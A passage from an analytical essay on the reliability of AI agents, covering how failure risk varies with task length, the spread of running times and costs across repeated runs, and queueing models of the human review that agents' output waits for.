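The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve, shifted by 1/k doublings of task length. With a constant hazard, k is 1, and succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For an agent with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the table shows what different values of k imply on five-hour tasks. A single run succeeds half the time in every row.

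| Hazard within a task | Succeeding twice is as hard as succeeding once at | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 11.9 hours | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 10 hours | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 7.1 hours | 43% |
| Each task always or never succeeds | 5 hours | 50% |

The gap between a constant and a rising hazard is only seven percentage points, so the test needs results from many tasks.

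In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task agree far more often than task length alone would explain. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each run depended only on the agent and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, which are close to its horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, only 3% of sets of six runs would have been all successes or all failures.

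The 83% figure may still understate how much agents vary in practice. It covers 26 models, old and new, on tasks from a few seconds to many hours, so it includes many tasks that were very easy or far too hard for the model attempting them. Mixed results were more common among the newer agents that Sediqin and colleagues studied on Terminal-Bench.

Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao reports, looked at four runs instead of two. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's first data release, and 2.39 times shorter in its second. At either ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to just over two hours, whereas a constant hazard would shrink it by a factor of four, to an hour and a quarter. In Zhao's model, the measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6, which is a rising hazard. Merlet Echavarría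 presents the ratios only as a gap in reliability.

#### Zhao's results

Zhao estimated 1/k for each model from the same two releases, which contain about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. A value above 1 would mean a falling hazard. In the main analyses, no model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1, so repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks.

Some results suggest the opposite. Zhao compared runs that METR had started at different times, to reduce the chance that runs agreed only because they shared a server or a fault. In the first release, all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1, with estimates of k between about 2 and 4. In the second, this was true of three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten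 leading models had an interval below 1. The apparent rise may therefore be partly due to the tasks whose lengths METR had to estimate.

The method also rests on assumptions that these data cannot confirm:

- Repeated runs of a task are independent. If they tend to agree for some other reason, such as a server fault that affects them all, the hazard seems to rise when it doesn't. Zhao's check for such agreement was weak. In simulations, it detected a true correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.
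- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR drew its short and long tasks from different collections, so this is doubtful.
- The single-run curve is log-logistic. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence against this, although Zhao's results for the leading models changed little when the analysis left out tasks shorter than 8 minutes.
- A two-hour task carries the same risks as the first two hours of a longer one. Without this assumption, k describes how difficulty varies with task length and not what happens as an agent works.

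The last assumption matters most for interpreting k. A k above 1 could mean that errors build up during a run, making an agent more likely to fail in its fourth hour than in its first. It could also mean that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents from the start. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task cut off at several points and running each version repeatedly. There is strong evidence that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, but until someone runs this experiment on real work, the evidence on whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works will remain weak.

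### Retries and checkpoints

The best kind of oversight depends on which explanation is right. If failures happen at random with a constant hazard, checking the work in stages saves a lot of effort. For example, an agent with a half-life of four hours might be given a four-hour task. If a reviewer finds mistakes only at the end and the agent has to start again each time, it will do eight hours' worth of work on average before it succeeds. If the reviewer checks after each hour's worth and the agent repeats only the failed part, the average falls to 4.8 hours. The reviewer then makes about five checks instead of two, though each covers less work. If the hazard rises because errors build up, early checks are even more useful.

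Retrying a task is a waste if the agent can never do it. If every run of a task at the agent's horizon were a coin toss, a second attempt would have a 50% chance of succeeding after the first had failed. GPT-5's results imply a much lower chance, because it always completes about a third of such tasks, never completes another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, then half of all first attempts fail, and two-thirds of those failures are on tasks it never completes. A second attempt would then succeed only about 17% of the time, so after one failure on such a task an overseer would often do better to give it to a person.

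## The spread of running times and costs

An agent can complete its task but take far longer or cost far more than expected. Engineers who run large websites have long dealt with a similar problem with response times. They usually set targets for a high percentile, such as the 95th or 99th, rather than the average, because a few very slow responses can affect many users but barely change the average.

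Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, explain this with a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second for one request in 100. A web search sends its query to a large number of such servers, each of which holds part of the data, and has to wait for the slowest. If a search needs 100 servers and their delays are independent, the chance that all of them are fast is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so 63% of searches take a second or more. In general, if each of n parts is slow with probability p, the share of slow requests is

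1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even if only one response in 10,000 is slow, almost one search in five will be slow when each search needs responses from 2,000 servers.

Rare slow responses also raise the average time when a search has to wait for many servers. A single server in the first example takes 20 milliseconds on average, but a search that waits for 100 of them takes about 640 milliseconds on average. In a real Google service, the 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for one randomly chosen server and 140 milliseconds for all of them to respond. It was 70 milliseconds for the fastest 95% to respond, so waiting for the slowest 5% accounted for half of the 140 milliseconds.

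### Tasks that wait for many sub-agents

Some agents divide a task among sub-agents and wait for all of them to finish. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a research agent that ran an average of about 20 searches at once and called a model to summarise the results of each. The table applies the formula to such tasks.

| Sub-agents that must all finish | Each is slow 0.1% of the time | Each is slow 1% of the time | Each is slow 5% of the time |
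|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% of tasks are slow | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

With 20 sub-agents, the median time for the whole task is the 96.6th percentile of the time for a single sub-agent, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. A developer who has measured only the typical time for a sub-agent will therefore badly underestimate how long the whole task typically takes.

These figures assume that sub-agents are slow independently of one another. If an overloaded server slows all of them at the same moments, only 1% of tasks in the middle column are slow, however many sub-agents there are. Shared causes therefore reduce the number of delayed tasks, although they make failures harder to handle when they hit a thousand copies at once.

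Costs add up, so independent variations partly cancel out in the total, as in a monthly bill for thousands of runs. Dividing up a task therefore makes its total cost vary less relative to its size, but makes its finishing time depend on the slowest part.

A task that can finish without some of its parts avoids most of the delay. Google's search systems sometimes return results once enough servers have answered. If a research agent ran 20 searches, each slow 1% of the time, writing its report once any 18 had finished would cut the share of late reports from 18% to about 0.1%. A coding agent can't do this when a program needs all 20 of its modules.

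### Duplicate requests

Google also reduces delays with what Dean and Barroso call hedged requests. If a server has not answered within the time in which 95% of requests normally finish, the software sends the same request to a second server, uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other request. This adds only about 5% to the load. In one test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a duplicate after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds while adding 2% more requests.

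Duplicating an agent's work is riskier than reading a value twice, because two agents told to refund the same customer may both send the money. Cancelling the slower agent halfway through may leave records partly updated. Dean and Barroso recommend the method mainly for operations that make no critical changes to stored data.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible (one example is sending an email to a customer). But if these actions were spread randomly across runs, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Certain kinds of agent probably take most of them, so duplication is fairly safe for some agents and dangerous for others.

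A duplicate also helps only if the task isn't the cause of the delay. Hedging works at Google because slowness often comes from interference on one machine. But a second agent may get stuck on a difficult task just as the first did.

A safer method is to give each agent its own copy of the files and have other software accept only one result. This suits programming, but it doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as phone calls. Google's canary requests are easier to adapt. Its search software first sends a request to one or two servers, and contacts the thousands of others only if those answer normally. A developer could similarly start one sub-agent and launch the other 99 only if it runs normally. This would add some delay but catch an instruction that makes every sub-agent hang.

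### What repeated coding runs cost

The best evidence on costs comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified four times with the same harness. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

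Spending more did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers ranked each task's four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off, though elsewhere they describe it as declining at the highest costs. In the more expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

Token use can grow much faster than the number of steps, because the model receives the whole history of the run again at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, a run with twice as many steps processes about four times as many tokens. The cost grows more slowly than token use, since providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

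#### Whether better instructions reduce the spread

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, clearer instructions made agents succeed more consistently. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, tested whether they also make costs steadier, using the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. He wrote 12 versions of each task's instructions, from a bare failure message to a description of the solution, and ran each version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

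Cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised the average cost by 29.7%, and by 115% on the most sensitive task, but barely changed the relative spread between repeated runs. The geometric standard deviation was typically 1.34 and ranged only from 1.29 to 1.40 across versions of the instructions. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a value of 1.34 means about two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount.

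Smékal concludes that the only way to make spending more predictable is to spend less. This is true of the absolute spread in dollars, which grew almost in proportion to the average cost, but the percentage uncertainty stayed about the same. The tasks were also easy for the model, which solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. Better instructions might still reduce the spread on tasks where a vague request could lead an agent to work for a long time on an approach that fails.

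The two studies agree about ordinary runs. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs would on average cost nearly twice as much as the cheapest, which is close to what Bai and colleagues found. With that spread, a 30-fold gap would be practically impossible, so the extreme cases probably involve something other than ordinary variation, such as an agent that got stuck or gave up almost immediately.

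### Why some runs take so long

Wang and colleagues measured eight agent applications, all running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, at loads that the server could handle. The 95th percentile of completion time was up to 6.6 times the median, mainly because some agents kept calling the model and their tools without making progress.

The two exceptions were DeerFlow, which strictly limits rounds of searching, and MagenticOne, in which a supervising agent ends stalled work. Each can be compared with another application that received tasks from the same dataset.

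| Application | Tasks | Model calls per request, mean | Model calls per request, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | Research questions | 69.6 | 143.8 | 2.1 |
| DeerFlow | Research questions | 14.7 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| CUGA | Web assistance | 7.3 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| MagenticOne | Web assistance | 43.7 | 54.1 | 1.2 |

The applications differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't prove that the limits caused the shorter tails. Stopping a run early also keeps its running time short, even if the answer is poor. MagenticOne is predictable, but its average request uses more than twice as many model calls as CUGA's 95th percentile.

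The spread in these figures comes partly from differences between requests. To measure the rest, the researchers ran a coding agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed. The number of model calls differed by 12.9 on average, or 76% of the mean. Smékal used the same harness, and his results imply that two runs of the same task would differ in cost by only about a third of the mean. Kimi K3 may be steadier because it is more capable, which would support the view that progress will reduce variance. His five tasks may also have given the agent fewer chances to get stuck.

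Percentiles are hard to measure precisely. The 95th percentile of completion time was 30% lower in one of those two runs than in the other, although the requests and their arrival times were identical. An overseer who sees a change of that size after an update shouldn't assume that the update caused it.

#### Delays outside the agent's control

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 4,641 requests through ten agent applications and found that completion times ranged from seconds to several hours. In five of the ten applications, tools and the software environment took at least as much time as the model. A virtual desktop accounted for over 70% of the time in one application, and running experiments accounted for 90% in another. Within a single coding run, the slowest command, installing a software package, took 171 times as long as the fastest,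 a simple text edit.

People also cause delays. In one day's records of 35,037 sessions with a commercial coding agent, the median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools and the rest waiting, for example for someone to approve an action or give the next instruction. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight.

Congestion on a shared server can also slow an agent. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows*, replayed recorded coding runs and changed only when each request went to the model. Their scheduler held some requests back and set priorities by how long each run had already taken and how much work its next step needed. This cut the 95th percentile of completion time by up to 71%, but made little difference when the server was lightly loaded. The agents'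 work was the same either way, so that part of the tail is not evidence about their behaviour.

Step count is therefore usually a better guide than elapsed time to whether an agent is stuck. But an overseer who only counts steps can miss a single command that never finishes, so some measure of time is needed too.

### The longest turns in Claude Code

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest turns grew longer while typical turns changed little. From October 2025 to January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

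The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of turns changed as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The first change alone could explain the drop. If newcomers doubled the number of turns but never gave Claude Code a long task, the turns that used to be the longest 0.1% would become the longest 0.05%, and the 99.9th percentile would fall even if existing users changed nothing.

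The newsletter Latent Space reports that the figure recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. That would fit the idea that better models lead to longer turns, although the earlier rise was smooth across releases. One rebound is also weak evidence, especially while the user base was changing quickly. Faster models and sub-agents that work in parallel also shorten turns, so the amount of work could increase greatly even if the percentile stayed stable.

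The most extreme turns can last far longer than the 99.9th percentile. In November 2026, rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* described a turn that lasted 23 hours, about 30 times the 99.9th percentile from January. Its 22 sub-agents used about two-thirds of the tokens. This is one user's account, but it shows how much work a single instruction can trigger when an agent can delegate.

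### When a long run is a warning sign

A long run may mean that an agent is stuck, or that it is working normally on an ambitious task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. Some of the longest turns may therefore come from the users best able to direct an agent.

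Suppose an overseer gets an alert whenever a run passes 30 minutes. Out of 1,000 runs, 950 are small repairs that normally take five minutes, and 19 of these get stuck and pass the limit. The other 50 are large projects, and 30 of them pass the limit while working normally. Only 19 of the 49 alerts are for stuck runs. If the overseer applied the limit only to small repairs, every alert would be for a stuck run, and no stuck run would be missed.

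It is hard to tell which tasks are small. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, about 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and about 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Where earlier runs of the same or similar tasks exist, they are a more direct basis for comparison.

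The most expensive of four runs of the same task was about as likely to succeed as the runs of intermediate cost, so stopping runs because they cost more than usual would cut off many that would have succeeded. Cost is a better sign of failure when comparing different tasks. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2, so models differ in how long they continue with a task they cannot do.

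An agent's actions can be more informative than its running time. An agent that keeps opening the same file without changing anything is probably wasting money, while one that passes more tests every ten minutes is probably making progress. These signs can mislead, because ordinary debugging involves editing and testing the same file many times. An agent that appears frozen may be condensing a long history so that it can continue, which took an average of 156 seconds in the commercial coding sessions that Chang and colleagues examined.

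Overseers have less and less time to look at each run. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. At that ratio, people need an automatic way to choose which runs to inspect, but an alert based only on running time would often send them to the most ambitious work instead of to stuck agents.

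## Human review as a queue

When a person has to review an agent's work, the work waits until that person is free. Queueing theory, which engineers first used to predict such waits in telephone exchanges, shows how two agents with the same average can make different demands on an overseer.

The reviewer is the server in this queue, and the agent's outputs are the arrivals. The arrival rate L is the number of outputs per minute that need review, and the service time T is how long the reviewer spends on each one. Utilisation, u = L × E[T], is the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work takes up. If u reaches 1, the backlog grows without limit.

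### One reviewer

Suppose outputs arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and one reviewer takes them in order. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

W = L × E[T²] / (2(1 − u))

Each of agent A's tasks takes 10 minutes to review. Agent B's tasks also average 10 minutes, but each takes either 5 or 55. If five tasks arrive per hour, reviewing either agent's work takes up 50 minutes of every hour, so u is 0.83. The average wait is 25 minutes for A and 81 minutes for B, because the second moment of review time, E[T²], is 100 for A and 325 for B.

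The second moment appears because more tasks arrive during a longer review, and on average each waits longer for it to end. During a review of t minutes, L × t tasks arrive on average, and they wait an average of t/2 minutes for it to finish. The review therefore causes L × t²/2 minutes of waiting, so a 55-minute review causes 121 times as much as a 5-minute one.

On average, a new task waits L × E[T²]/2 minutes for the review in progress to finish, counting zero if the reviewer is free. It also waits for the tasks ahead of it in the queue. There are L × W of these on average, and each takes an average of E[T] minutes, which adds u × W minutes. So W = L × E[T²]/2 + u × W, and solving for W gives the formula.

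| Tasks per hour | Utilisation | Average wait, agent A | Average wait, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 25 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 55 minutes | 179 minutes |

B's wait is always 3.25 times A's, but the difference grows from two minutes at one task an hour to about two hours at 5.5. A reviewer with plenty of spare time can ignore the variance. A busy one would have to accept 3.6 tasks an hour instead of five to keep B's average wait down to 25 minutes, so in this example the variance reduces useful capacity by about a quarter.

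### Work that arrives in bursts

Agents' outputs often arrive together, for example when several sub-agents finish at once. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes an account that sent 12 pull requests (proposed code changes) to the database project Apache DataFusion in under three hours. Kingman's approximation covers such cases:

W ≈ u/(1 − u) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × E[T]

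Here c_a² is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, and c_s² is that of the review times. When tasks arrive at independent random moments, c_a² is 1 and the formula reduces to Pollaczek–Khinchine. For agent B, c_s² is 2.25. If arrivals are bursty, with a c_a² of 4, B's average wait at five tasks an hour rises from 81 to about 156 minutes.

With bursty arrivals, Agent A's wait rises from 25 to about 100 minutes, which is longer than B's wait with ordinary random arrivals. Spreading out the work may help as much as making the agent more consistent. If tasks arrived exactly every 12 minutes, A's tasks would never wait, while B's would still wait just under an hour. The approximation is most accurate when the reviewer is nearly fully occupied.

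### When AI help lengthens the wait

AI can also change the average review time and the variance at once. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that either does each task itself or has an AI system draft it. A person checks each draft for r hours. Some errors escape, and each returns later as R hours of rework, so the human time per task is

T = r + M × R

where M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not. In their example, a manual task takes an hour on average, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back and need another 2.3 hours on average. The mean human time falls to 0.85 hours, while the squared coefficient of variation rises to 1.25.

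The table applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to this example. The last column shows how variable AI-assisted work can be before it waits longer than manual work.

| Tasks per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, with AI | Wait plus work, manual | Wait plus work, with AI | Highest allowable squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 hours | 0.20 hours | 1.14 hours | 1.05 hours | 0.58 |
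| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours | 1.55 hours | 1.56 hours | 0.75 |
| 0.76 | 1.74 hours | 1.75 hours | 2.74 hours | 2.60 hours | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours | 5.95 hours | 3.96 hours | 2.58 |

Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI help shortens the wait. The manual team is then so close to its limit that even a modest saving in average time outweighs the extra variance. In general, Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI help shortens the wait if

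(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − Lτ_A)/(1 − Lτ_H)

where τ is the mean human time per task, c² is its squared coefficient of variation, and H and A stand for manual and AI-assisted work. They call the right-hand side a variance budget. It grows when AI saves more time, and also when the manual team is busier.

AI help lengthens the wait for review but also shortens the work, so it never delays the average finish by much more than a minute at any arrival rate in this example. When a task arrives every two hours on average, AI help adds about nine minutes of waiting and saves nine minutes of work. The longer wait matters mainly when something can go wrong before the review begins.

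If the manual team is overloaded, AI help can stop the queue from growing endlessly. When 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the example's team would keep up if it used AI for more than 61% of them. Above 1.18 tasks an hour, no amount of AI help would be enough. If a team can already keep up without AI and all tasks are alike, the wait is shortest when it uses AI for either every task or none. A team that can tell which tasks suit AI may well do best using it for only some of them.

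### Why busy reviewers check less

The formulas so far treat the time spent on a review as given, but a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to shorten it. Bartolucci and Vivo derive how much a reviewer should check. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability π, an escaped error does K of harm, and an hour of checking costs θ because it delays other work. If r hours of checking reduce the chance that an error escapes to πe^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill, the expected cost is

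θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a checking time of ln(κKπ/θ)/κ hours. This is positive only if π exceeds θ/(κK), so the reviewer should let less risky drafts through unchecked. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, drafts become riskier on average, which raises the risk threshold for checking a draft from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% risk of error would get about half an hour of checking before the change and none after it. The reviewer has good reason to skip it, because the delays from checking it would outweigh the errors avoided.

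This example probably overstates how far a sensible reviewer would raise the threshold, because it holds the harm of an escaped error constant. If errors come back to the same team, correcting them takes hours that have also become more valuable. Including an average of 1.5 hours of rework in the harm would lower the two thresholds to 8% and 17% at the same values of θ. However congested the queue became, the threshold could not exceed 1/(2 × 1.5), or 33%.

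The model also takes the arrival rate as fixed. An overseer who can slow the agents down doesn't have to choose between long delays and unchecked work.

Psychology gives another reason to expect weaker checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research that mental overload makes people rely on shortcuts and grow complacent about automation. It adds that oversight rules rarely account for whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. The queueing model predicts less checking even from reviewers without these biases, so training alone would not solve the problem.

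Patent offices provide some evidence from outside AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Several reviewers

Reviewers who share one queue can handle variation better, because a long review occupies only one of them. If c reviewers can each do μ reviews an hour, the average wait is

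W = P / (cμ − L)

where P is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a task arrives. The Erlang C formula gives this probability:

P = B / (Σ aᵏ/k! + B), with B = aᶜ / (c!(1 − u))

The sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1, a is L/μ, and u is L/(cμ). The formula assumes that review times are exponentially distributed, with a coefficient of variation of 1. A standard approximation for other distributions multiplies the wait by (1 + c_s²)/2, which is 0.5 for agent A and 1.625 for agent B. In every row of the table, five tasks arrive per hour for each reviewer, so utilisation is 83%.

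| Reviewers | Exponential review times | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 2 | 23 minutes | 11 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

With ten reviewers, the difference between the agents shrinks from 56 minutes to about three. Variance in review time may therefore hardly matter for a large team, but only if anyone can review anything. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a study by the economists Chen and Stratton in which people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. So a company with fifty engineers may have many queues with one or two reviewers each.

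#### How long an action can wait

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses the Erlang C formula in a proposed system for controlling agents while they run. The system pauses certain actions until a person approves or rejects them. Besanson compares the average wait for a reviewer with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo it without growing cost. If the wait is longer, human approval comes too late to be effective. The proposal requires the system to refuse an action if nobody is available in time, since allowing it would remove oversight when reviewers are busiest.

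An average wait shorter than the window is not enough, however. In Besanson's purchasing example, a manager has ten minutes to rule on an order of €50,000 or more. Suppose five managers receive 25 such requests an hour, and each takes ten minutes on average. The average wait is 7 minutes, so this staffing passes the test. But the share of requests that wait longer than t is

P × e^(−(cμ − L)t)

which is 27% for ten minutes. The system would refuse many of these before a manager had even looked at them. (The true share would be a little lower, because refused requests leave the queue.) With six managers the figure is 5%, and with seven it is 1%. Staffing for the average therefore leaves a large tail of missed decisions.

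Besanson's formula also uses only the average review time, so it would give agents A and B the same wait. One suggested remedy for a long wait, escalating earlier, could make the wait longer because, as Besanson acknowledges elsewhere, a stricter rule also sends more cases to reviewers.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

A fault that affects every copy of an agent can send a lot of work to reviewers at once. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an AI system that switches between stable periods and periods of drift. During drift, the same risk score means a higher chance of costly errors. For each task, a controller either accepts the AI's answer or sends it to human experts.

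Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy is to send work to human review when its risk score exceeds a threshold, and that this threshold rises as the backlog grows. Drift makes errors more harmful, which is a reason to send more work to reviewers, but it also makes future congestion likely, which is a reason to save their time. The threshold falls during drift only if the first effect outweighs the second, and Wang and Rachev assume that it does.

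Their most useful result is that if safety rules require more reviews on average than the staff can handle, no policy can both follow the rules and prevent the backlog from growing endlessly. Suppose the rules require people to review 5 tasks a minute in stable periods and 9 during drift, and the staff can handle 6. If drift takes up 20% of the time, the average requirement is 5.8 and the backlog stays finite, though it may be long. At 30%, the average is 6.2, and a company that follows the rules has to hire more people or accept fewer tasks.

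The simulation is less convincing. It gives a cost of 58.4 for a fixed threshold, 27.0 for one that responds to the backlog and 26.1 for one that also responds to drift. But the fixed threshold it tested left reviewers almost idle. They had an average of 0.22 tasks at a time and received less than 3% of the work, though they had time for 60%. If the costs are per minute, as they appear to be, the stated parameters imply that a fixed threshold that sent reviewers the riskier half of tasks would cost only about 22, less than the supposed optimum. The simulated savings therefore deserve little weight, though the proofs do not depend on them.

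Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. They suggest studying fatigue in later research, since overloading reviewers could make them less accurate as well as slower.

### Priorities and working speed

Most of agent B's disadvantage disappears if the reviewer can recognise long reviews in advance and do short ones first. At five tasks an hour, short reviews would wait about 22 minutes and long ones about 130. The average wait would fall from 81 minutes to 32.5, and nine tasks out of ten would wait less than agent A's do.

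This works only if the reviewer knows a rule that predicts which of B's reviews will be long. Otherwise the reviewer finds out that a review is long only after starting it, although setting aside reviews that run long would help.

Reviewers can also put important work first. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), a DataFusion maintainer says he now concentrates on contributions from people who use the software. This gets the most important work reviewed sooner, but it doesn't shorten the average wait unless the important reviews also tend to be short. In an overloaded queue, some of the other work may never be reviewed.

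The reviewer's speed matters even more than order. If the reviewer spends a fifth less time on each of agent B's tasks, the average wait falls from 81 to 26 minutes, almost the same as agent A's. Variance may therefore lead to hurried reviews instead of long waits. If the reviewer tires and takes a tenth longer, the wait rises to more than three hours.

The formulas also describe long-run averages, so a company that clears its backlog every evening will have shorter waits than they predict. If the queue starts empty each morning, agent B's average wait would not reach 81 minutes within an eight-hour day.

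### Review backlogs in 2025 and 2026

Field data show that agents have put pressure on reviewers, at least in software. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to Lamb, and the project responded by limiting how many each contributor could have open. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, that the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling and that some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them.

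*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells an AI review tool, so it had an interest in that answer.

These sources measure volume and average delay, not the variance of review times. A growing backlog is a sign that work is arriving faster than people can review it, in which case the average workload is the main problem. The data therefore confirm that review is congested, but do not show whether less consistent agents make it worse.

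#### Whether scrutiny has fallen

The largest study suggests that reviewers have mostly kept up their standards. Chen and Stratton, whose working paper Woodruff summarises, analysed 655 firms that adopted AI coding agents at different times. After adoption, pull requests rose by 35.7%, the wait for a reviewer by 59.9% and active review time by 58.5%. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

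The figures only partly support Woodruff's conclusion that the typical firm responded by reading more carefully. Chen and Stratton estimate that total review labour rose by 43.4%, but this is only about 6% more per pull request, and the amount of code per pull request also grew by about 6%. So reviewers seem to have spent about as much effort on each line as before, and much of the extra time in "active" review was probably waiting between rounds of comments. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others.

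By contrast, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of declining scrutiny in open-source projects. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during 2025 and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

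The model of a congested reviewer predicts this result, but Yu and colleagues could not establish the cause. They had no measure of code quality, and all the agents received updates during the period, so the approvals might reflect better code. The pull requests did not get smaller, so a drop in size cannot explain the approvals. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards all code.

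Other studies of open-source projects have found mixed results. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. They also found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

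The measured review rate also depends on which projects are included. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 61% of agents' pull requests received no review. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones received no review. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests in these projects and 31% of the human ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool rather than assessments of the code.

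#### Whether AI reviewers relieve the queue

Human capacity would matter less if AI could do the reviewing, but so far the evidence that AI reduces the burden is weak. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The most overloaded people may have been the most likely to use AI, which would hide a real benefit.

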